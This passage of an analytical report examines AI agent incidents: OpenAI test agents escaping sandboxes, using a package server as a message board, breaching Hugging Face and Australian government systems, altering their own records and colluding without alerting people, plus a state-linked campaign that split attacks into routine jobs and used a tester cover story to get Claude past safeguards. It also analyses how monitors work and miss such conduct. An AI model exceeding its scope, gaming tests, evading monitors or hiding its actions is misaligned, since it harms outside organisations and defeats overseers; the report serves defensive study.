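OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it tested them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products. The agents worked in sandboxes (closed-off software environments) with no direct internet access. They could install software packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its internal network.

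A detector trained on ordinary office traffic would flag almost every ExploitGym run, while one trained on earlier ExploitGym runs would treat exploit code as normal. Neither would separate permitted attacks from unpermitted ones, because these differ in their target and route.

| Action | Within the authorised scope | Outside the authorised scope |
|---|---|---|
| Running exploit code | Against the assigned software | Against Artifactory or Hugging Face |
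| Using Artifactory | To install packages | To leave messages for agents in other runs |
| Going online | In runs that OpenAI had given internet access | In any other run |
| Obtaining the flag | Through the specified vulnerability | By any other means |

Some agents had no permitted way to succeed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Runs on unsolved tasks therefore deserved closer monitoring than the rest.

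### Late May: internet access that nobody had allowed

The message board began during training. On 12 May, an agent that could not reach a protein database file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given many runs the same Artifactory login, with write access, so the agents didn't have to break in.

By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and several instances of disallowed internet access. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company knew of the internet access as early as late May. But OpenAI's report does not include the team's explanation or any action it took. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident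 response still did not know about the message board.

The team could have compared each run's connections with that run's own network permissions, which varied because OpenAI allowed only some workloads to fetch web pages through a controlled cache. A run without internet permission that reaches an outside server has left its scope, whatever the agent intended. The team could also have checked whether separate runs were supposed to exchange information at all. The May tasks that OpenAI describes were ordinary ones, such as completing a spreadsheet, so a hacking test could not have excused unauthorized connections or exchanges between runs.

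### 27 June: an alert that the test seemed to explain

A month later, a security tool raised an alert for port sweeps in OpenAI's research environment. A port sweep contacts many computers to see which services respond. Intruders often start with one, but so do administrators checking their own networks. Responders traced the sweeps to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

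OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. They probably accepted the test as the explanation, since the agents had been told to hack. The test does explain the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agents had permission to scan this network. Similarly, someone hired to test the security of a company's website doesn't automatically have permission to enter its payroll system.

If the responders had asked whether the run was allowed to use Artifactory this way, they already had the facts to answer no. Artifactory was there to supply packages and was not the assigned target, and OpenAI had meant to keep the runs isolated from one another. If they had stopped the run and inspected the server, they would probably have found that agents had gained administrator rights on it the evening before. OpenAI did not discover this until 5 July, and until then agents kept using the server to run commands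 and share credentials.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this alert and the observations in May among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Hacking tests presumably set off many alerts, and OpenAI has not published how many its staff handled that month or how many were harmless.

### 5 July: a repaired server and a quick restart

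Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents took Artifactory down. The outage led to an alert the next day, and responders found unauthorised user accounts, package collections and configuration changes. Together these showed that someone had gained administrator control of the server.

OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a vulnerability in one service. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. A rebuilt server came online on 6 July, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

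Repairing the vulnerability did not change what the agents would do when they got stuck. OpenAI had trained its internal research model, which later did most of the work in the Hugging Face attack, while the earlier message board and internet access were still available. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy (cep), a think tank, argues that patching a specific vulnerability is no longer enough, and that what matters is whether a system reaches the same state again by another route.

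The agents did so almost at once. OpenAI says they first connected to the outside at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. That was about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues reviewed. A new message board appeared later that day.

Before restarting, OpenAI could have tested the boundary as a whole. For example, it could have run a few agents on tasks that no model had solved and checked whether they contacted anything besides the target and approved packages. It could also have checked whether one run could read what another had written. The logs may also have contained a warning. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server within twelve hours of its coming online. If agents made these attempts, they were still trying to get out, even though the repair stopped them.

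### 19 and 20 July: the missing half of the evidence

Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice the break-in while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's own data.

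The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned unusual requests from roles associated with Artifactory to an identity system, the software that controls what each account can do. Agents had attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, in an attack that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Responders again traced the activity to ExploitGym, but this time they did not accept that the test justified it. They began stopping the runs at 17:37, although they still had no indication of a link with Hugging Face.

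On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server while investigating. Each company held part of the evidence, and they could identify the attacker only by comparing it.

OpenAI could have asked Hugging Face on 17 July whether any of the attack traffic had come from OpenAI's network. It was running hacking tests, and twelve days earlier it had found a compromised server in its research environment. Only Hugging Face could say whether it had agreed to an attack on its systems. Asking then would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have prevented some of the damage at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents there read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios, these included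 credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI invited three people to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They report that the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the main message board. Those 1,200 had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents launched. If it was 20,000, about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack.

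The investigators could establish coordination without a null model because the messages identified senders, recipients and assignments. A monitor's results would still have depended on the choice of peer group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Attacking Hugging Face was therefore normal among agents on the board, though unusual among all the agents in the test.

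A baseline for Artifactory would probably have worked better than one for the agents. The part of its storage that served as the main board held about 20 million entries, and about 1.2 million of those belonged to messages and files. Wijk and colleagues estimate from a first inspection of a sample that fewer than 5% of the remaining entries came from ordinary use. Artifactory is a package store, but hardly any of the activity in that part of it involved installing packages, and a monitor could have detected this without interpreting the messages.

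The agents' motives would have been a poor guide to whether this was an attack. OpenAI says they were looking online for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI ran none. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scoring and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to inspect these classifications carefully. On either account, the agents wanted to cheat on a test and had no evident wish to harm Hugging Face, but they had no right to enter its systems.

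Agents also gave one another permission, and they developed conventions for assigning work and for holding or vetoing actions. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the email because it considered this social engineering. The agents could not authorize access to systems that belonged to OpenAI or Hugging Face, even though such rules can make a transcript look orderly and supervised.

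### What the investigators could not check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though they used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They therefore could not assess the origins of the behaviour in training or the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. They also did not examine how well the safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation, or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI later took up this last question in its wider review of agent activity.

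The investigators had incomplete data. They received a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which they think cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, and some altered parts of the records of their own actions. OpenAI selected the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say the removals did not affect their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

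The investigators had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so they had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, such as omitting a large amount of data from a draft chart. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

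An agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that summarised the case failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. An AI monitor that treats such approval as authorisation would let through malicious changes that other agents had approved.

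The overall account is still well supported, because the investigators could trace messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the classifications of motives.

### Monitoring what agents write before they act

Many language models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. A second model can read this text together with the agent's actions and flag signs of cheating or deception.

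OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) presented this as a promising way to supervise advanced models, which often openly stated plans to cheat. But when OpenAI penalised such "bad thoughts" in training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent. OpenAI therefore advised developers against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

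Written reasoning is especially useful when attacking is the assigned task. A record of commands shows that an agent attacked a server, but its reasoning may also show whether it thought the server was its target. One agent in the July incident wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged going beyond what was intended. They saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

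Somebody has to read this reasoning, because the agents did not report one another. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting a person, but no agent did.

Küsters writes that the monitoring system designed for this purpose seemingly failed to detect the behaviour. He was relying on a talk OpenAI staff gave on 5 August, before the company published its full report. OpenAI has since explained that it had mainly monitored reasoning in internal coding work. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company acknowledges that its monitors for such behaviour were not active in the evaluations where the incident began. The July incident is therefore weak evidence of how well they would have worked. All the alerts that led to investigations came from infrastructure: a port sweep, an outage and unusual identity requests.

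### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

In Section VIII.D of its report, OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have identified the incident as unsafe. It discusses three of them, and the evidence for each is different.

The first is the set of classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI says they would have flagged the agents' high-risk output in ExploitGym. They surely would have, but ExploitGym consists of hacking, so they would presumably also have flagged permitted attacks on the assigned software, and the flags would have been little help in finding attacks that were not permitted.

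OpenAI also tested its models with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its level under the simpler instructions common in research. This would be a large improvement, but it concerns prevention, not detection. Its effect on a large population is also uncertain, because if 700 attackers became seven, those seven could still share what they found. In July, a handful of discoveries was enough to draw in hundreds of agents.

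The most relevant safeguard is auto-review, in which another model checks actions that need elevated permissions before the agent can carry them out, and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every transcript it tested from the incident. But the report does not give the number of transcripts or the share of permitted actions that auto-review would also have flagged. Without that share, readers cannot tell whether auto-review distinguishes authorised attacks from unauthorised ones or flags both alike.

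### The claim of a warning more than a day ahead

In section IX, OpenAI says it plans to collect the same basic account and network data across all its research environments, add sensors and decoys that reveal intruders, and build a way to stop evaluations quickly. It is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

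OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team before the agents breached Hugging Face. In October, the company published the result of replaying the recorded activity through its expanded monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

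The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But it is OpenAI's own assessment, made after the event, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it appeared, and checking its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI also says it used hindsight to make its retrospective reviews better at finding this type of behaviour. If the monitor was improved with the same hindsight, the July incident is no longer a fair test of it.

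OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Thirty hours earlier, at 22:38 on 9 July, agents had already been reaching the internet for almost two days. An alert half an hour after their first connection would have come more than three days before the breach, so OpenAI probably counted from a later escape on the night of 9 July. If so, the replay result does not show whether the monitor would have flagged the first two days of internet access and messages, which were already outside the authorised scope.

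In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This live case is better evidence than a replay because it shows that the system can detect new behaviour while a run is still in progress. But one success doesn't establish how many escapes the monitors miss or how many harmless runs they flag.

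### Finding the signal in millions of runs

Küsters objects that recognising bad behaviour in one transcript after the fact is different from raising a useful alarm during normal operation. In his view, a signal that appears across millions of runs has no usable hit rate, and nobody has yet solved this problem of base rates. He wrote before OpenAI published its claim about paging, but his objection applies directly to it because OpenAI replayed activity that the company already knew to be an attack.

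The strength of the objection depends on the signal. An intention to hack appears in nearly every ExploitGym transcript, so it is useless as an alarm. A statement that the agent is about to attack a system outside its task should be much rarer, though an agent may also write one while deciding against the attack.

OpenAI's October design reviews suspicious runs in stages to reduce false alarms. Probes that use little compute first check for patterns in the model's internal activity. A reviewer model then reads the recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can examine the full history. For sensitive workloads, another stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

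A hypothetical example shows what such stages can achieve. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 runs leave their scope, and that each of three stages passes on 95% of these and 5% of the harmless runs. One stage alone would produce about 50,000 false alarms for 95 true ones. If the stages err independently, all three together produce

$$0.05^3\times 999{,}900\approx 125\ \text{false alarms}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^3\times 100\approx 86\ \text{true ones}$$

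About 41% of the alarms would then be real, which a security team could manage. But the stages may well make the same mistakes. If exploit code in a permitted attack triggers a false alarm in the first model, it will probably trigger one in the next model too, and the number of false alarms could remain in the thousands. Comparing the transcript with network records helps because the records add information missing from the agent's text. OpenAI has not published false-alarm rates that would show how well the stages work together.

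Paging staff earlier would have helped only if they had acted. On 27 June, they received an alert, identified the run that caused it and let it continue. Under OpenAI's new plan, staff must pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof, but staff could still make the same error by dismissing an alert as false because it came from a hacking test. The rule works only if an alert counts as false only when the activity stayed within its authorised scope.

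A monitor could check part of that scope automatically. Each ExploitGym task has one assigned target, so the monitor could compare every connection with a short list of that target and the approved package sources. This check would have exposed the traffic to Hugging Face if the monitor had recorded where Artifactory forwarded the agents' requests. It would have missed the first message board, because agents used a valid login on a server they were allowed to contact. To catch that, the monitor would have had to examine what the agents wrote there or their reasons for writing it.

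## OpenAI's agents on public websites: data gathering or intrusion

Unlike an agent in ExploitGym, an agent researching a question on the open web has no single assigned target that its operator could check its connections against, because any public site might hold the answer. The owner of a site has even less information than the operator, since they receive the agent's requests but don't know its task, can't read its reasoning and often can't tell which company runs it.

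### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that, according to the company, one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI says its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics.

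Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. At around four or five in the morning on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to a statistics portal that Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got past the portal's public interface and retrieved both public and non-public data.

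Services Australia did not notice the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. The portal publishes figures for the public, and some visitors surely use scripts at odd hours, so a new visitor before dawn would not be unusual. As with Artifactory, a baseline of the server's normal behaviour would probably have been more useful than one of its visitors' behaviour. A server that publishes tables should have little need to list its own program files for a visitor or store a file the visitor created, and OpenAI says the agent made it do both.

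OpenAI does not dispute that this was an intrusion. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the company's models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The agent was only looking for a spending figure, and OpenAI found no sign that it had read anyone's medical records, but its harmless purpose did not give it permission to read the server's internal files.

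In its review, OpenAI also found activity at three other Australian bodies. The table summarises what the company says its agents obtained, according to IT-Online, and how far that settles whether they had permission.

| Public body | What the agents obtained | Was it permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics; the agent also ran commands and wrote files | No |
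| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Software settings, logs and website metadata, through a public crime map | Doubtful, since the map is there to show crime figures, although the system returned the rest on request |
| Victorian Department of Health | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics, with an access key that someone had left exposed | Unclear; OpenAI says it depends on the health agency's access policies |
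| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public | Probably yes for the statistics, but no for the failed attempts to bypass access controls |

TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) says the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to the Medicare portal and that the other sites involved public information. That is too generous to OpenAI in the two middle cases, because logs and software settings are not public information in the way crime statistics are, and finding a key does not give the finder the right to use it.

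### Public figures from the United Nations

The agents that queried a UN trade database were looking for data that anyone may read. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* describes a report by Rowan Howard-Jones, an independent researcher who counted more than 16,000 queries to UNCTADstat, the statistics platform of the UN's trade and development body, between 13 April and 19 June 2026. When ordinary requests failed, the agents tried other ways to get the figures and got around a limit on what the platform releases in response to a standard request.

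Howard-Jones considers it "highly likely" that OpenAI operated the agents. Some requests carried labels such as CHATGPTTEST1, and there was a link to a public wiki that OpenAI's agents had apparently used before. Anyone can put a label in a request, so the labels alone prove little. However, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries*, OpenAI told TechCrunch that some of the activity overlapped with cases it had already investigated, so at least part of the attribution is probably right.

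The 16,000 queries over 68 days average about 235 a day, or one every six minutes. An ordinary download script making two requests a second would send that many in less than two and a half hours. The queries may have come in bursts, but an alarm based on volume could still have missed most of them. An alarm sensitive enough to catch them would also have flagged many economists using the site.

TechRadar notes that nobody has classed the activity as a hack, because the information and the access keys involved were public. Anyone may read public data, but the owner still decides how programs may fetch them and how quickly, because it pays for the server and other visitors have to share it. An agent that deliberately works around such a limit has left its authorised scope, even if anyone could have looked up the same figures by hand.

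The damage is not comparable to that at Services Australia, and no one has confirmed a breach of the UN's systems. OpenAI classes excessive querying as lower-risk, which is reasonable for deciding what to investigate first, but that classification doesn't show whether the UN had allowed the queries.

### What a notice establishes

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began searching the records of earlier training and evaluation runs for other organisations that its agents had affected. By 26 September, it had notified more than 100, according to the company update quoted by Zahn in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. OpenAI sends a notice if a model bypassed security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of a service. It also sends one when in doubt, including when it can't tell whether the data were meant to be public.

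A notice therefore shows that OpenAI found activity in its own records, attributed it to its models and thought it might have been improper. OpenAI says that a notice does not mean a model accessed private information or compromised a system. The total of 100 is also not a count of break-ins, because it combines very different events. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* lists the company's categories, which range from bypassing access controls to "agent spam", posts that agents leave on other people's sites and that someone may have to clean up.

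A notice can also understate what happened. On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, OpenAI said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. Recipients therefore have to investigate for themselves, and a late or badly addressed notice makes that harder. According to Information Age's timeline, OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. Services Australia's security team confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, nearly three months after the breach.

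An organisation that has received no notice can't conclude that OpenAI's agents left it alone, because OpenAI is still sending notices as its review proceeds. It expects to send more, some about events from months ago.

### Why finding an intrusion later is easier than catching it

The review covers about 50 petabytes of records from what OpenAI calls "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Zahn says a broad search picks out possible cases, three passes by AI reviewers narrow them down, and human investigators examine what remains. The review uses about 7,000 graphics processors and costs more than half a million dollars a day. One month in, OpenAI had found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face.

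A live monitor has to judge an action before the agent takes the next step, when only the first part of the trace exists. The Medicare episode seems to have lasted about an hour. The investigators who had documented it by 12 August could read the whole trace, and they already knew from Hugging Face what kind of behaviour to look for. If their first search turned up too many harmless runs, they could refine it and search again. Their success does not show that a monitor would have raised a useful alarm in June.

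The Indian Express describes a basic design from METR for live monitoring that, like OpenAI's auto-review, checks actions before the agent carries them out. If an action looks harmful, the monitor pauses the evaluation and a person decides whether to clear it. METR identified several ways this can fail: the criteria may not cover the action, the monitor may never receive it, the agent may evade detection, or the person may wrongly clear it. But when such a monitor works, it can keep an agent out of a server, whereas a search afterwards can only show the owner what the agent took.

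A search can also miss incidents because it depends on complete records. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University in Australia, told The Indian Express that roughly one in five of the agents involved in the Hugging Face breach had tried to tamper with their records. Outsiders have found some cases before OpenAI did. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that more than 15 incidents came to light in the two months after the company disclosed its role in the breach, that outside researchers uncovered many of them, and that in several episodes OpenAI had not noticed its agents' behaviour for months.

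Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, found some of these cases. It reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a civil rights website of the US Department of Education. It also reported that OpenAI's agents had bypassed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's controls against automated visitors. OpenAI says attempts to bypass the institute's access controls failed. The two accounts may describe different events, or different controls, since a site can block automated visitors separately from how it keeps data secret.

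The overlap between the two searches could show how much both have missed. Biologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If OpenAI finds *a* cases, outsiders independently find *b*, and *m* cases are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{a\times b}{m}$$

If OpenAI had found 100 cases and outsiders 20, with ten in common, the estimated total would be 200, so OpenAI would have found about half. That total would probably be too low, because both searches tend to find the conspicuous cases, which increases the overlap. Intrusions that left few records might appear on neither list.

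### When a test reaches someone else's system

The visit to the Medicare portal took place during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, which Services Australia had not agreed to take part in. Its staff had to validate the vulnerability, investigate, and secure the server, much as they would have after a criminal attack.

Other organisations that test agents have had the same problem. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, carried out 122 test runs. In ten of them, or about 8%, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic reached three outside organisations. Seetharaman and colleagues report that Google and Meta have said they found similar behaviour by their agents.

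These figures don't show whose agents are the most intrusive. The institute's figures count runs and actions, while those for Anthropic and OpenAI count organisations. An operator that searches its records thoroughly will also report more cases than one that hardly looks.

An agent can have permission from the target but not from the tester, or the reverse. An agent that opens a public web page against its instructions has disobeyed the tester, but the page's owner will hardly mind. If a tester tells an agent to attack someone else's server, the attack is an intrusion even though the agent is following instructions.

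### A refusal followed by another route

In an interview with The Indian Express, Arora argued that a monitor should raise an alarm whenever an agent meets a refusal and then looks for another way in. The idea is attractive because a refusal is one of the few moments when a site's owner tells an agent what it may do. The refusal is also recorded in the trace, while most information about permission has to come from outside it.

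Websites refuse requests for many reasons, and an agent that gave up each time would be of little use. Suppose an agent requests a spreadsheet of medicine spending and the server replies that it is too busy. The agent waits a minute, then downloads the same file from the government's open-data site. The agent did nothing wrong by taking another route, because the refusal was about load rather than permission and the owner itself offers the file at the second address. If the agent had instead sent hundreds of requests a second until one got through, it could have slowed the site for everyone else.

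The UN case is ambiguous because the agents kept trying after being refused, but the figures they wanted were public. An investigator would need to ask the platform's managers why the limit existed, whether their terms allow automated downloads and whether the queries slowed the service. The agents were at most a nuisance if the limit was a software quirk that nobody minds programs avoiding, but if the managers had set it to restrict automated access, the agents overrode a decision that belonged to the managers.

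In the Medicare case, the files were not public and nobody had given the agent access to them, which is enough to make it a breach. It is less certain that Arora's signal would have caught it at the right moment. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Albanese as saying that the agent had found a way around blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". But in the published timeline, the refusal came from the Institute of Health and Welfare, and the agent then went to a different agency. That move was innocent, since a human researcher who can't find a figure at one agency will also try the next. The agent's earlier attempt to reach non-public data and its later access to internal files were not innocent. A monitor that flagged the failed attempt would have raised the alarm earlier and for a better reason.

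Sometimes the new route's only purpose is to get around the refusal. OpenAI's agents had turned a little-used German programming wiki into a message board. TechSpot reports that when a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup whose name began with ZZZ. The moderator's deletions were a refusal, and the agent chose a name that would delay the backup's deletion. This is almost enough evidence to conclude that the agent had exceeded what the wiki's owner allowed.

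Used alone, the signal would produce mostly false alarms because breaches are rare. If 300,000 of 1,000,000 research runs included a refusal followed by another route, and 100 of those were breaches, only one flag in 3,000 would be correct. A second check could discard every case in which the site's owner openly offers the new route. If that removed 99.9% of the harmless flags and none of the breaches, about 300 false alarms would remain beside 100 real ones, so a quarter of the alarms would be correct. That improvement depends on knowing what each site's owner permits.

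OpenAI had the whole trace and could have connected the failure at one agency with the access at the other. But the Institute of Health and Welfare could have seen only the failed attempts, and Services Australia only the successful requests. Arora similarly argues that when agents from different companies deal with one another, no single company can follow the full chain of events.

A site's owner can still count the requests its own system refuses. Arora lists slow, persistent attempts among the behaviours that current monitors are likely to miss, and one query every six minutes fits that description. If many of the queries to UNCTADstat failed, a cumulative sum of failed requests could have exposed the pattern within days, even if no single day's traffic looked unusual. The platform's managers could then have blocked the queries or asked the sender to stop, without first establishing whether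 the sender was a student, a company's agent or a thief.

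## The GTG-1002 campaign: attackers who claimed to be testers

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its language model, Claude, to break into other organisations' systems while pretending to test their security. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number, although some coverage, including CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, presented 30 as the number of organisations breached.

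### An attack divided into routine requests

The group used Claude Code, a product in which Claude writes and runs code. The human operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be doing defensive testing. In a web summary with the same title, Anthropic says the operators told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. Neither version includes the prompts, so outsiders can't check the wording.

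Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous uses of its models, told Congress in December that the attackers made the false claim "in some instances", according to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). They may therefore not have made it with every request.

The group had also built software that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network, checking whether a password worked or extracting data. Separate Claude agents did these jobs without the context that would have shown what they were for, and Anthropic says each job looked legitimate on its own. Graham testified that the group spread the work over many accounts and hid its connections behind a network it controlled.

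So the campaign was a collective anomaly, but looking at the jobs together would not have shown whether it was an attack. Penetration testers, whom clients pay to break into their own systems, also scan networks, exploit weaknesses and try the passwords they find.

### What Anthropic detected, and when

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. Graham testified that one of the company's automated systems, which include pattern-matching rules and classifiers for hacking, prompted staff to investigate. This happened within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

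Two weeks is a long time for agents this fast. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and get into a system, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. The operators' reviews added less than half an hour in total. Even with further work between the two stages, a monitor that waits for sustained activity will probably raise its first alarm after the first theft.

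At the peak of the campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" in its web summary and corrected this the next day.) The speed shows that a program was doing most of the work, but a legitimate firm that tests with agents would work just as fast. The operators' schedule doesn't distinguish them from testers either. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that they mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic treated this as supporting evidence of a link to China, but employees of a Chinese testing firm would keep the same hours.

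The group's behaviour after breaking in fits the cover story less well. It had Claude sort stolen data by intelligence value, and it seems to have passed its access to other teams. A tester may copy a few records to prove that a weakness is real, but has little reason to rank a client's data this way. This evidence appeared only after the group had the data.

### What outsiders could not check

Investigators who describe an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers, so that others can search their own records for them. Anthropic's report contained none. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations therefore couldn't tell whether they had been victims too. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the techniques were all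 off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them.

The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts the report with one the security company Volexity published a month earlier, which also described suspected Chinese hackers using language models but included indicators. The Stack also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

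Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to make them public. An organisation without an agreement still depends on Anthropic to notify it. BleepingComputer says its requests for technical information went unanswered.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that critics also doubted how much of the work Claude had done. Anthropic's estimate of 80–90% covers only the tactical work. Klein acknowledged that building the software behind the campaign was the hardest part and took a lot of human effort. Claude also produced passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

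None of this criticism contradicts Anthropic's account of the cover story. Outsiders would need the prompts to confirm it, because indicators of compromise would not be enough. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, listed the prompts among the missing details. The account is still believable because, as Murray notes, people have used role-play to get around chatbots' safeguards since the first days of ChatGPT.

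### Why a free claim proves almost nothing

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a model should immediately flag anyone who asks it to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. But defenders ask for this all the time. Whether claiming to be a tester should count for or against someone depends on how often testers and attackers each make that claim.

Bayes' rule, used earlier to calculate how many alarms are real, can also be written with odds. For a piece of evidence *E*,

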